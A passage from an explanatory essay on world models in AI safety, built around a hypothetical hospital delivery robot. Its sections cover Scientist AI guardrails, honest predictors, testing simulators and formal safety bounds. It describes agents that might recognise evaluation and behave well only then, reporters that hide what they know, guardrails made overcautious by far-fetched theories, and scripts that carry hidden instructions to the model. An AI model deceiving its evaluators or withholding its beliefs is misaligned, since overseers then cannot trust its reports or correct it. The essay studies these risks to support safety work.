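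In this proposal, an internal state representation replaces the environment assumptions. If researchers could read all of it, they would not have to trust the AI's answers, but they would still have to check whether its knowledge was accurate. An AI trained on recordings in which a side door never opens may represent the door as part of the wall. A nurse reading the model might notice the error, which is an advantage over an opaque predictor. If nobody noticed, a new policy trained on that model would learn to drive past the door at full speed.

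### A probability for every theory

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that understands the world but has no goals. Its world model generates theories that explain the data and gives each one a probability. A second part, the inference machine, uses these theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the chance that each proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

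The probability of a theory τ, given the data D, follows Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

P(D | τ) is the probability of the data D if theory τ is true. P(τ) is the theory's prior probability, before any data. It halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times smaller. Bengio and colleagues expect this to lower the prior of theories that contain a hidden agenda, because the agenda takes extra bits to describe.

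Ordinary training can settle on one theory even if another fits the data equally well. Suppose the delivery robot plans to enter the corridor but has little information about a closed side door. One theory is that the door leads to a storeroom, which makes the chance of a forbidden entry 0.1%. The other is that it leads to a staff room where a shift is about to end, which makes the chance 40%. Given the data so far, the storeroom theory has a probability of 90% and the staff-room theory 10%.

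| Estimate | Chance of a forbidden entry | With a limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The leading theory alone | 0.1% | Go |
| The average of both theories, weighted by their probabilities | 4.1% | Go |
| The cautious theory | 40% | Wait |

The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.1%. This would stop the robot if the limit were 1%, but it is only about a tenth of the real risk if the staff-room theory is true. The last row uses a method from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). The method multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts and adopts the theory with the largest product. The products are 0.0009 for the storeroom and 0.04 for the staff room, so the guardrail uses the staff-room theory's estimate of 40%. If the room is a storeroom, that estimate is 400 times too high, and the robot waits unnecessarily.

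### What the cautious estimate guarantees

The 2024 paper proves that if the observations are independent of each other, the cautious estimate will eventually never fall below the true chance of harm. A robot's observations depend on where it chose to go, so it needs a different version. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm that any of these theories predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true chance, provided that

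α < δ × P(τ*)

where P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true theory. If the storeroom and staff-room theories started out equally probable and the hospital wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The staff-room theory, now at 10%, easily stays in. But if it takes 20 bits to write down the true theory, its prior is about one in a million, and α has to be below 5 in 100 million. The guardrail must then respect a vast number of far-fetched theories, some of which will predict harm from almost anything.

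Bengio and colleagues saw this overcaution in a simulated gambling game with ten options, where too large a payout caused an explosion. With a small α, the guardrail rejected nearly every move, so there were few explosions and little reward. A guardrail that used the average prevented all explosions when the risk limit was strict, but allowed frequent ones when it was looser. The limit applied to each move separately, and a 10% risk on every move gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion in a 25-move game.

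There is no guarantee if the true theory has a prior of zero. This is another form of the coverage premise in a safety proof. If none of the theories includes the linen lift, even the most pessimistic one will not account for people stepping out of it. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and suggests at least giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed.

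The vault problem also arises in this mathematics. "Harm has occurred" and "the records show harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so such data cannot favour the first theory over the second. A reporter trained to give a single answer has no protection against this, but the guardrail can keep both theories, and with a small enough α it very probably will. If tampering with the records is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the tampering before it happens.

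### LawZero's case for honesty

Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". In 2026, LawZero published two accounts of how this would work. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March) gives a non-technical overview, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, summer) gives a formal argument.

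The design begins by rewriting the training data, a step LawZero calls contextualization. If a Flat Earth website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record only that the website stated it. Only direct measurements, the results of computations, and proofs appear as plain factual statements. During training, the predictor must consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of why somebody made the claim. People then put their questions in the factual form to get an estimate of what is true rather than what someone would say. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that a predictor trained this way has no incentive to imitate deceptive or self-preserving behaviour in human writing.

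The second ingredient, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions. The predictor may forecast those effects, but gains nothing by bringing them about. The paper's main theorem is that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. Estimating either number would require a concrete design, but the paper specifies contextualization only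 as a list of requirements.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates the probabilities that follow from its data and prior, unaffected by the effects its answers might have. They write that this "allows for fallibility", and that their guarantee is relative to those probabilities, not to the truth. Their theorems do not settle whether the data are good enough to reveal a particular hazard, and they do not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An honest predictor whose data include nothing about the linen lift could approve a trip that ends in a collision.

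In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold what it knows but will not lie, so people can trust it when it is highly confident. If the theory is right, they can trust that the answer reports what the system believes. To trust what the answer says about the corridor, they also need evidence that the system's beliefs about corridors are accurate.

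The AI may also fail to report its beliefs faithfully. In the 2026 design, it reasons partly in ordinary sentences from the start, which reduces the need for translation, but the sentences have to mean what people take them to mean. Bengio and colleagues assume that "the claim is true" will become the preferred explanation for people's statements because a single fact can explain many of them. This assumption resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, and they say that such premises need empirical testing. The predictor might instead learn to treat "X is true" as "well-informed people would say X", which explains most statements equally well and differs only when everyone is mistaken. It would have to learn the difference from direct measurements in the data. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words and that ELK is "not fully resolved",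 although they argue that the guarantee does not require a full solution.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online essay, objects that the plan ignores the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. Bengio and colleagues had acknowledged part of this danger in 2025, writing that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking what an agent would do, doing it, and feeding the results into the next question. They proposed laws and regulation, as well as using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers. The 2026 theorem does not cover misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

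The essay also expresses doubt that the method would work in practice. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the relevant techniques only on short theories in specialised fields. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. Until LawZero publishes the results, the case for Scientist AI rests mainly on theory.

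### Telling a false report from a false belief

If the delivery robot can answer questions, the safety officer needs to know the cause of any wrong answer. The officer can look for it by comparing the robot's answers with its predictions. In a mock corridor, an actor hides behind a trolley and steps out whenever a bell rings, and the robot watches until it has had a fair chance to learn the pattern. The actor then hides again, and just before the bell rings, the officer saves the robot's predicted video and asks the robot whether anyone is behind the trolley.

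| Does the predicted video show the actor stepping out? | The robot's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Occupied | The robot knows about the actor and reports it |
| Yes | Empty | The robot knows about the actor but does not report it |
| No | Empty | The answer may be faithful, but the belief is false |
| No | Occupied | The reporter is guessing, or uses information that the predictor ignores |

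The failures in the second and third rows lead to the same accident but need different repairs. In the second, the manufacturer has to retrain the reporter, and more recordings of the corridor will not help. In the third, the predictor needs better data or a longer memory, and an honest reporter would make no difference.

If a guardrail gives probabilities, the officer can collect all the entries it gave about a 1% chance of being forbidden and check what share actually were. If the share is closer to 5%, either the guardrail's beliefs or its reports of them are wrong, and the officer should stop relying on it until the manufacturer finds out which.

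Passing such tests is good evidence about situations the officer knows how to stage. A human simulator that imitates a well-informed safety officer would also pass. It would fail only when something happened in the corridor that the officer could not have recognised.

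## The world model as a source of risk

In the proposals by Christiano, Ruthenis and Bengio, an AI's knowledge of the world helps keep people safe. Researchers who catalogue AI risks instead treat the world model as a component that may be wrong, that an attacker may corrupt, or that may help an agent with bad goals. The hospital's safety officer would have to inspect the model much as they would the robot's brakes.

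### Technical, alignment and human risks

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) defines world models as "learned internal simulators of environment dynamics", which makes them learned predictors. Parmar argues that engineers should treat them as rigorously as flight-control software, because a planner acts on whatever the models predict.

The paper separates models that drive actions from models that generate video. If the delivery robot plans with a predictor, it can act on a wrong prediction before anyone has seen it. A video generator makes scenes for people or other systems to use, so Parmar is more concerned about bias, tampering with its training data, and misuse. This division depends on how people use a model, not how it works. Parmar puts Google DeepMind's Genie in the video group, but Waymo has adapted Genie 3 to test the software that drives its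 cars.

Parmar sorts the risks into three categories. The technical risks include misleading sensor data, corrupted training data, errors that grow over a long rollout, and conditions unlike those in training. The alignment risks arise when an agent has the wrong goal and uses its predictions to pursue it. The human risks arise when people trust the predictions too much. According to research Parmar cites, people base their trust on a system's average performance and adjust it slowly after rare failures. A nurse who has seen the robot stop 500 times may therefore step out without looking on a day when its lens is smeared.

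An attacker might only be able to put things in front of the robot's camera, or might be an insider with access to its training data. The hospital can supervise its corridors, but it depends on the manufacturer to protect the training data.

### What Parmar measured

Parmar tested one of the technical risks in an experiment. If a network treats each camera image separately, a misleading image affects only the decision based on that image. A predictor with a memory might carry the error forward into later predictions. Parmar measures this with a ratio:

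Aₖ = (error in the predictor k steps after one disturbed input) ÷ (error in a memoryless network that receives a disturbed input at step k)

One step after the disturbance, the results were:

| System | A₁ |
|---|---|
| Small network with a memory | 2.26 |
| The same network after retraining on disturbed inputs | 0.92 |
| Small network with a memory and some randomness | 0.65 |
| A test version of DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4 | 0.026 |

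Parmar reports the fall from 2.26 to 0.92 as a 59.5% reduction from retraining. This suggests that the defence is worth trying, but the experiment is weak evidence of danger. The small network started with random weights and had not learned to predict any real environment. Its ratio fell to 1.01 after two steps and 0.02 after five. Parmar counts a disturbance as persistent only if the ratio is far above 1 beyond the first step, so this one was not persistent. Over 30 steps, the disturbance changed the total reward by less than 0.2%.

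Parmar notes that the first and last figures in the table differ by a factor of about 87, and warns against applying the 2.26 to production systems without testing them. The paper also suggests a pass mark for developers, a ratio below 5 after ten steps. The small network had a ratio of 0.000126 at that point before any retraining, so it would have passed by a factor of nearly 40,000. Parmar calls the paper's pass marks starting points, not certified standards. The hospital would need measurements from its own robot and a limit based on how large an error the robot can tolerate near people.

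### From predicting a corridor to foreseeing consequences

Parmar bases the paper's claims about deception on theory and other researchers' findings, and did not test them. An agent with a world model could, in principle, simulate its own evaluation, recognise when people are testing it, and behave well only then. This would require a model that represents the evaluators, a policy that can respond to them, and a goal that deception serves. Parmar writes that the possibility "is not a hypothetical", citing signs of such behaviour in other trained systems, but is more cautious in the closing remarks, writing that nobody has directly demonstrated deceptive alignment in frontier world models.

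"World model" changes meaning during this argument. A predictor trained on corridor video can forecast where a nurse will walk, but it contains nothing about the safety officer's test plan or what happens to robots that fail. To deceive the officer, an agent would need a general ability to foresee consequences, including an understanding of people, institutions and its own situation. A robot with an excellent corridor predictor might lack this ability, and a language model might have it without any separate predictor.

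Foresight would probably help an agent that wanted to avoid correction, so the argument is plausible for capable agents. But the measurements on small networks don't support it, and the officer could not rule out deception by inspecting the component that predicts corridor traffic.

### Following an error through the system

In their October 2026 survey of 163 works, Wang and colleagues divide the use of a learned predictor into six stages, from data to feedback. An error at any of them could cause the same collision:

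| Stage | A possible error in the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | No recording shows anyone stepping out of the linen lift |
| State and memory | The robot loses track of a patient behind a pillar |
| Dynamics and imagination | The predictor has a nurse walking the wrong way |
| Evaluation and planning | The planner gives a forbidden entry too low a cost |
| Action and control | The brakes respond half a second late |
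| Feedback and update | The robot records a near miss as a successful delivery and learns from it |

Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. More recordings might fix the problem with the linen lift but would not fix the one with the brakes. A collision alone rarely reveals which stage was at fault, and they leave the cause unresolved when there is not enough evidence to identify it.

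Wang and colleagues distinguish what suffices for a task from what suffices for safety. A predictor that ignores a patient sitting against a corridor wall may suffice for the task, but not for safety. Some training methods deliberately remove visual details that do not affect the reward. Wang and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that the details are irrelevant to safety.

### Errors that change a decision

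Many prediction errors do no harm. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes something about the choice that matters for safety, such as which plans are acceptable or which one looks safest. They compare a reference model M with an altered model M′:

DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise

Here z is the robot's internal state, A is the set of plans it is considering, and G lists the safety-relevant facts about those plans according to the model.

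Suppose the robot may enter the corridor only if the predicted chance of meeting someone is below 1%, and G records whether that condition holds. If an update changes a prediction from 20% to 40%, the robot waits either way, so the difference is not decision-critical. A change from 1.1% to 0.9% is far smaller, but it causes the robot to enter. An average of prediction errors would give more weight to the harmless change.

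The result is only as reliable as the reference. If the old and new versions of the predictor both omit the linen lift, they may agree on every plan and both be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the robot's choices with outcomes from an independent simulator or a controlled test site, though they do not claim that this is an established standard.

### How far a piece of evidence reaches

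Wang and colleagues sort safety evidence by the kind of outcome it measures. At the model level, researchers check predictions. At the planning level, they check which plans the system prefers and whether those plans are acceptable. Behaviour-level evidence comes from actions the system carried out. Operational evidence covers longer use, including how quickly people detect faults and whether an update brings back an old problem.

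A separate scale, from E1 to E4, records how directly a study tested the world model:

- E1: the study tested the learned predictor itself, or its contribution to planning or learning.
- E2: it tested a neighbouring component through which an error could pass.
- E3: it tested the whole system without isolating the predictor's contribution.
- E4: it supplied background, such as a definition or a general mechanism.

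These are categories, "not a quality ranking". If the manufacturer shows that its predictor is 99.9% accurate on recordings, the evidence is E1 but only at the model level. If the robot enters a mock corridor 3,000 times without breaking the rule, the evidence is E3 and at the behaviour level. The officer learns more about the danger to patients from the second result. But it does not show that the predictor kept the robot from breaking the rule, because a separate proximity sensor might have stopped it each time.

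Operational evidence is scarce. Wang and colleagues found that most studies test a single detector, controller switch or software release, and few follow a system through repeated updates. A hospital that plans to keep its robot for ten years would have little published research to rely on.

### A safety check that can itself be wrong

A robot can also use a world model as a safety check, predicting the result of each movement and blocking any that look dangerous. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, warn of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action appear certified. An attacker who corrupts the world model could weaken both the robot's planning and its protection. If the manufacturer also uses the model to generate training data, the damage could spread to robots that train on that data but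 never contained the corrupted model.

The most detailed measurements of such a check come from software agents, which can use a text-based world model to predict what a command will do before they run it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a script meant to delete old project files. The script passes the check because the world model's prediction assumes a setting found on one popular platform. The real computer lacks that setting, so the script deletes system files instead.

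One study tested two publicly available models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, on 700 short scripts designed to be hard to predict. Each model had to predict exactly what each script would print, and its prediction was compared with the script's actual output when run on an isolated computer.

| What made the script hard to predict | Qwen-AgentWorld, output right | Code World Model, output right |
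|---|---|---|
| Dependence on devices, networks or the current time | 5% | 11% |
| Randomness or the order in which processes run | 31% | 9% |
| Details of the installed software | 41% | 9% |
| Long computations | 48% | 31% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
| Code that looks like a familiar routine but differs from it | 91% | 31% |
| Instructions to the model hidden in the script | 96% | 55% |
| All scripts | 48% | 23% |

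Imgrund and colleagues report failure rates of "up to 95%", the result for Qwen-AgentWorld in the top row. That figure comes from the worst of seven categories in a test designed to be difficult, so it does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. A wrong prediction may also be harmless. If a script prints the time, a prediction that is one second off counts as a failure. For the same 100 scripts, Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, a number that signals success or an error, 87% of the time.

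More worryingly, both models predicted the wrong exit code for most of the scripts that failed. Over all 700 scripts, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 91% of the exit codes correctly and Code World Model 77%. But 612 of the scripts finished successfully, so a program that always predicted success would score 87%. The other 88 ended in an error or ran out of time or memory. Of these 88, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right code for fewer than half, and Code World Model for about two. A safety check is meant to catch such cases, but they are rare enough that a model can get most of them wrong and still look accurate overall, like the probe that always answered "empty".

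Neither result measures successful attacks on a working agent. Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a check and published no complete attack.

They consider the problems in the first four rows of the table fundamental, and think better models could fix the other three. For example, no program can determine how long every other program will take to run. But a safety check does not always need the exact answer. If a script may print X or Y depending on chance, a sound abstraction would include both possibilities, and the verifier would approve the script only if both were safe. The text-based models usually predict only one. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that asking for several predictions may reveal others, but these may not include the dangerous one.

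Their broader advice is to treat the world model as an untrusted component. The computer should enforce its own limits on time and memory, whatever the model predicts. The robot's equivalent would be a brake that responds to a proximity sensor even when the predictor rates the way ahead as clear. When a script needs a random number or a date, the agent can choose the value beforehand and use it in both the prediction and the real run.

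### Simulators as evidence of safety

Developers also use learned world models to show that a finished system is safe. Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model as part of its simulation work, which it calls one of three pillars of "demonstrably safe AI". The model generates what a car's cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, would record in a given scene. Engineers can change the weather, rearrange other road users or request something extremely rare, such as a tornado or an elephant. By then, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and its software had covered billions more in simulation.

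These simulations can reveal weaknesses that road tests would almost never find. If the software fails to avoid a simulated elephant, engineers can investigate why, even if the elephant is not quite realistic. If the software succeeds, the result is evidence of safety only to the extent that real elephants move, and appear to the sensors, as they do in the simulation. Waymo says the tests create "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but its announcement gives no figures for how closely the simulations match reality.

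A simulation is hardest to check against reality in the situations where it is most useful. Waymo can compare simulated traffic with its large record of ordinary driving, but it stresses that the model can also generate situations its cars have never encountered, which that record doesn't cover. Waymo can also use the model to replay a real drive with a different action, to see whether a car that gave way could safely have driven more confidently. The recording isn't enough to determine this, because the other road users were reacting to a car that gave way, so the answer depends on how the model predicts they would have reacted to a more confident one.

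Zhang and colleagues argue in their Stanford policy brief that using a learned environment in place of the physical world gives regulators something new to regulate. Rules for generative AI have mostly concerned the content a system produces, and rules for AI agents concern what they may do. Regulators now also need to know whether the learned environment is valid for its intended use. Zhang and colleagues find that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging this in safety-critical applications.

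The problem is worse when developers use the same model for training and testing. In the brief's example, a world model underestimates how easily cars skid in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast, then passes its test because the test has the same error.

The hospital could face the same problem. Suppose 10% of people fail to step aside for the robot in time, but only 1% fail to in the manufacturer's simulator. The robot learns to rely on people moving, and a simulated test of 1,000 encounters produces about ten conflicts, while the same number of encounters in the real corridor would produce about 100. Simulating a million encounters would make the 1% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

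Zhang and colleagues add that the most useful simulator for a product is often the vendor's own, because it includes private details of the sensors and known faults. A public agency might then be unable to tell whether a product is safe in general or only under conditions that the vendor selected. The brief calls for independent parties to run the tests and choose the conditions. It recommends that regulators keep requiring field tests until better methods exist. The brief discloses that its institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and that one co-author, Fei-Fei Li, heads World Labs, which sells world models.

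Conventional simulators need validation too. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, notes that weapons programmes check their simulators against decades of test data. Tran expects learned models to extend simulation to areas that have no validated tool today, but not to remove the need for physical evidence. Developers working in those new areas would start with the least data for checking the model.

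### Prediction and assurance

A simulator could predict the corridor very well and still leave out information that a safety case needs. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, written for the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, Zou (2026) distinguishes predicting what will happen from assurance, which gives people justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe, including when an assumption fails or a sensor degrades.

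Zou argues that learned models usually leave out the assumptions behind a safety claim, limits on uncertainty, causes and effects, and the conditions under which the system may operate. For instance, a predictor may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer deciding when a vehicle should stop needs to know how its safety changes as visibility gets worse, and why. A better sensor may help if accidents in fog happen mainly because the cameras detect less, but it may not if they happen because other drivers brake late.

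*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a remedy that uses "world model" in another sense. Its world models are readable, machine-verifiable representations of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. For the hospital robot, these might cover the lighting, the door speeds and the state of the sensors. Such a model is much closer to the environment assumptions in a safety proof than to a video generator, although it also describes the robot's own condition.

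The causal model would give the safety officer a list to check, which a learned predictor would not, but the list could still omit the linen lift. The officer might use the causal model to decide when the robot may operate, use a learned simulator to look for situations missing from the list, and test both against the real corridor.

### What a verifier has to check

The officer should first establish what the hospital or manufacturer uses the world model for. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a response to the policy brief, argues that the duty to validate a model should depend on its intended use, not its type. A video generator that makes brochure pictures needs no safety test. But if the manufacturer uses the same generator to train or certify the robot, the officer needs to know what it must represent, what real evidence shows that it does,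 and where it stops being reliable.

To test a simulator, the officer can stage encounters in a mock corridor and run the same ones in simulation. The most dangerous error is rating a plan as safe when it leads to a forbidden entry. If 300 plans rated safe lead to no forbidden entries in the mock corridor, the officer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such ratings are wrong under those conditions. The manufacturer should not choose the encounters or see them in advance. Rare events recorded by robots elsewhere are especially useful, provided the manufacturer has kept them out of the simulator's training data.

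Resistance to attack needs its own tests, because errors caused deliberately differ from ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues advise reporting whether an attack changed only a prediction, or also the plan, the robot's movement and the outcome for people. A defence that withstands one fixed disturbance may fail against someone who knows how it works and can try again. The officer should therefore ask whether the testers knew about the defence and could adapt their attacks to it.

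An alarm helps only if it leaves enough time to act. The robot enters the corridor one second after its check. If a monitor takes 0.6 seconds to detect a bad prediction and the brakes take another 0.5 seconds to stop the robot, it will already be in the corridor. The officer should measure both delays together on the real robot, and check that the robot does not avoid accidents by abandoning most of its deliveries.

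The approval has to cover a particular combination of predictor, planner, sensors and safety limits. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions before each update, using a fixed set of cases and any newly discovered hazards, with the pass marks set in advance. If the hospital goes back to the old version, it must restore the whole combination and test it before the robot returns to work.

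The robot also needs a time-stamped record of what it sensed, the state it inferred and what it did, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for any system that acts in the physical world. After a collision, the officer could use the record to see whether the robot missed the nurse, predicted her path wrongly or braked too late. Someone at the hospital must have the authority to stop the robot while the officer investigates.

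## When evidence for one meaning supports a claim about another

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. Zidan and colleagues observe that in reinforcement learning the phrase often means just a learned transition function and a reward predictor. Elsewhere in AI, it increasingly means a general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about causes.

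This makes results hard to compare. Chu and colleagues point out that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, while a reinforcement learning researcher judges it by whether an agent does better with it, so a paper can report strong progress by one standard and not be comparable by the other. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of robot benchmarks, separates models that predict a compressed state, models that predict the video frames that follow an action, and models that generate video. No single kind responds to actions, runs in a loop with a robot, and is also easy to compare with ordinary robot policies in one test.

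*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) explains how two meanings of "world model" came to be conflated. The narrow meaning is a model that predicts the results of actions, and the broad one is any model that predicts or generates future states. Video is much easier to collect than recordings of what follows from different actions in the same situation. Once video generators were good enough to seem like a way to model the world, people began to call them world models too.

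The hospital's safety officer could therefore receive a sound result about one kind of world model and draw a conclusion about another. Five such inferences might lead the officer to approve the delivery robot. Each lacks a premise, which the manufacturer can sometimes supply.

### "It acts well, so it has an accurate model"

If the robot has made 10,000 deliveries without a forbidden entry, the officer can't conclude from that record alone that it has learned how people move through the corridor. The porters may have got into the habit of holding the side doors shut whenever they hear it coming, and a robot whose policy ignored people could then have the same record.

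A system can perform a single task well in stable surroundings without an accurate model. The Manhattan route model trained on shortest routes, for example, almost always gave valid directions until researchers added detours. The theorems of Richens and colleagues show that the inference from good performance to an accurate model holds when the agent succeeds at a wide range of long goals in an environment that fits their assumptions. A robot that accepts only the name of a ward has not shown that it can succeed at such a range of goals.

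### "It represents the corridor, so it foresees the effects of its actions"

A probe may show that the robot's network represents whether the corridor is occupied, but this is only information about the present, which is all that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires.

Even a network that predicts the future can be wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose it learns from 1,000 recordings in which a person drove the robot up to the corridor and decided whether to go in. The drivers could hear footsteps, but the recordings have no sound. The drivers went in 900 times, and somebody appeared 9 of those times. They waited 100 times, and somebody appeared 60 of those times. The network learns that people appear 1% of the time when the robot goes in and 60% of the time when it waits, as if going in kept people away. If people come out regardless of what the robot does, a robot that always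 went in would meet somebody on about 7% of trips.

To supply the missing premise, the manufacturer could collect more of the scarce recordings by having actors repeat the same movements in a mock corridor while a coin toss decides whether the robot goes or waits. If the network's predictions match what happens after both actions, that is evidence that it can predict their effects, at least in the situations the actors staged.

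The same caution applies to realistic video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, supports an earlier judgement that OpenAI's video generator Sora has some preliminary understanding of physics but is not strictly a simulator. The Shanghai team adds that a generator can produce very realistic futures but still be unreliable for control, because it loses track of hidden objects or predicts the wrong response to an action.

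### "Its predictor is accurate on average, so planning with it is safe"

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a rarely used shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. The robot's world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it.

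The predictor can still be accurate on nearly every recorded trip, because so few of them included the shortcut. This is model exploitation, and LeCun's guardrails would not prevent it.

The missing premise is that the predictor is accurate on the plans the robot chooses. The manufacturer has to measure that accuracy with the finished policy.

### "Its predictor can serve as the premise of a proof"

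A learned predictor and the environment assumptions in a proof are two meanings of "world model" that can properly be joined, because both describe what follows from a state and an action. The predictor may be wrong, so the proof also needs a limit on its error. Researchers have tried to supply this limit in two main ways.

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) learn a small model that a program can check completely. They start with a trained policy, and the verifier doesn't need to know the rules of its environment. A network groups the environment's continuous states into a finite set, then learns the transitions between them and a simplified version of the policy. On five standard tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, the models had between 512 and 16,384 states. The program then calculated the chance of failure in each model. For the pole,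 it was about 3%, with later failures counting for less.

A formula connects the small model to the original environment:

average difference in behaviour ≤ (L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ)

L_R is the model's average error in predicting rewards, L_P is its average error in predicting the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Both averages are over the situations the simplified policy encounters. Engineers can estimate averages by sampling, which makes this bound much more practical than the simulation lemma.

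The resulting bounds are very loose. For the pole, L_R was 0.005, L_P was 0.40 and γ was 0.99, so the bound is (0.005 + 0.396) / 0.01, or about 40. Two probabilities of failure cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 40 is compatible with any real failure rate. The same calculation for the other four tasks gives bounds between 15 and 68. The real differences may be small, since the simplified policies performed about as well as the originals, but the measured errors do not prove that they are. To guarantee a difference of at most 1 in 10,000, the two errors would have to total about one in a million.

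An average also gives little protection in rare situations. Delgrange and colleagues give a second bound, for two particular states that the network has merged into one. This bound loosens in proportion to how rarely the agent visits those states, so it is weakest for cases like the patient who sits on the corridor floor once a year. The method also requires that the network never merge a safe state with an unsafe one. It ensures this by copying a "safe" or "unsafe" label from the real state into the discrete one, so somebody must already have a reliable way to label real states.

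#### A margin around each prediction

The other approach uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a margin around its next prediction. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine it with reachability analysis, which works out all the states a system could get into. For the delivery robot, a simple version would go like this:

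1. Engineers train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and then fix the robot's policy.
2. The robot makes 1,000 runs of 50 steps each, from starting situations drawn at random. For each run, the engineers record the largest gap between a predicted state and the real one.
3. They sort the 1,000 gaps from smallest to largest and take the 901st as the margin. A new run then has at least a 90% chance of staying within the margin at every step.
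4. For a new starting situation, they predict 50 steps ahead and surround each predicted state with the margin. The result is a tube of possible states.
5. A program checks whether the tube contains a forbidden state. If it doesn't, the starting situation passes.
6. They repeat the last two steps for 2,000 new starting situations and count how many pass.

The guarantee is

P(the whole run is safe) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

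Here N is the number of starting situations tested and v is the share that passed. The chance that a run leaves its tube is at most α, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting situations. Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every situation passes, the formula gives only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%.

The corridor's specification allowed one bad shift in 10,000. Lowering α to that rate would take at least 9,999 recorded runs and would leave none of that allowance for the other sources of doubt.

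This method works even if the network is a black box, and the margin covers randomness in the environment as well as the network's mistakes. Because the recorded runs come from the finished policy, the margin also reflects where that policy takes the robot. If the robot tended to take the shortcut, the runs would include the forklifts. The method therefore supplies much of what the claim about average accuracy lacked.

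Ma and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated control problems, the largest of which used 72 numbers to describe the situation. In the pole problem, their policy was guaranteed to have a high chance of staying safe for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five rival methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two rivals did well with drones over longer periods, but only because their drones had learned to stay roughly in place.

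The guarantee depends on assumptions that a hospital would find hard to meet. The robot has to observe the whole state, which Ma and colleagues name as the most important open problem. The new runs also have to resemble the recorded ones. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that correcting for changed conditions requires known likelihood ratios, which measure how much more or less likely each situation has become. A hospital that reorganises its shifts would not know these ratios, so it could not apply the correction.

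The theorem also assumes that a run has a 90% chance of staying in its tube from every starting situation, but standard conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average. If 5% of runs start during an emergency, the tube could be wrong in every emergency and still be right in more than 90% of all runs. Replacing v × (1 − α) with v − α makes the theorem work with only the average guarantee, and the result with these figures is still about 83%. But that 83% is an average over all runs, so the officer cannot apply it to emergencies.

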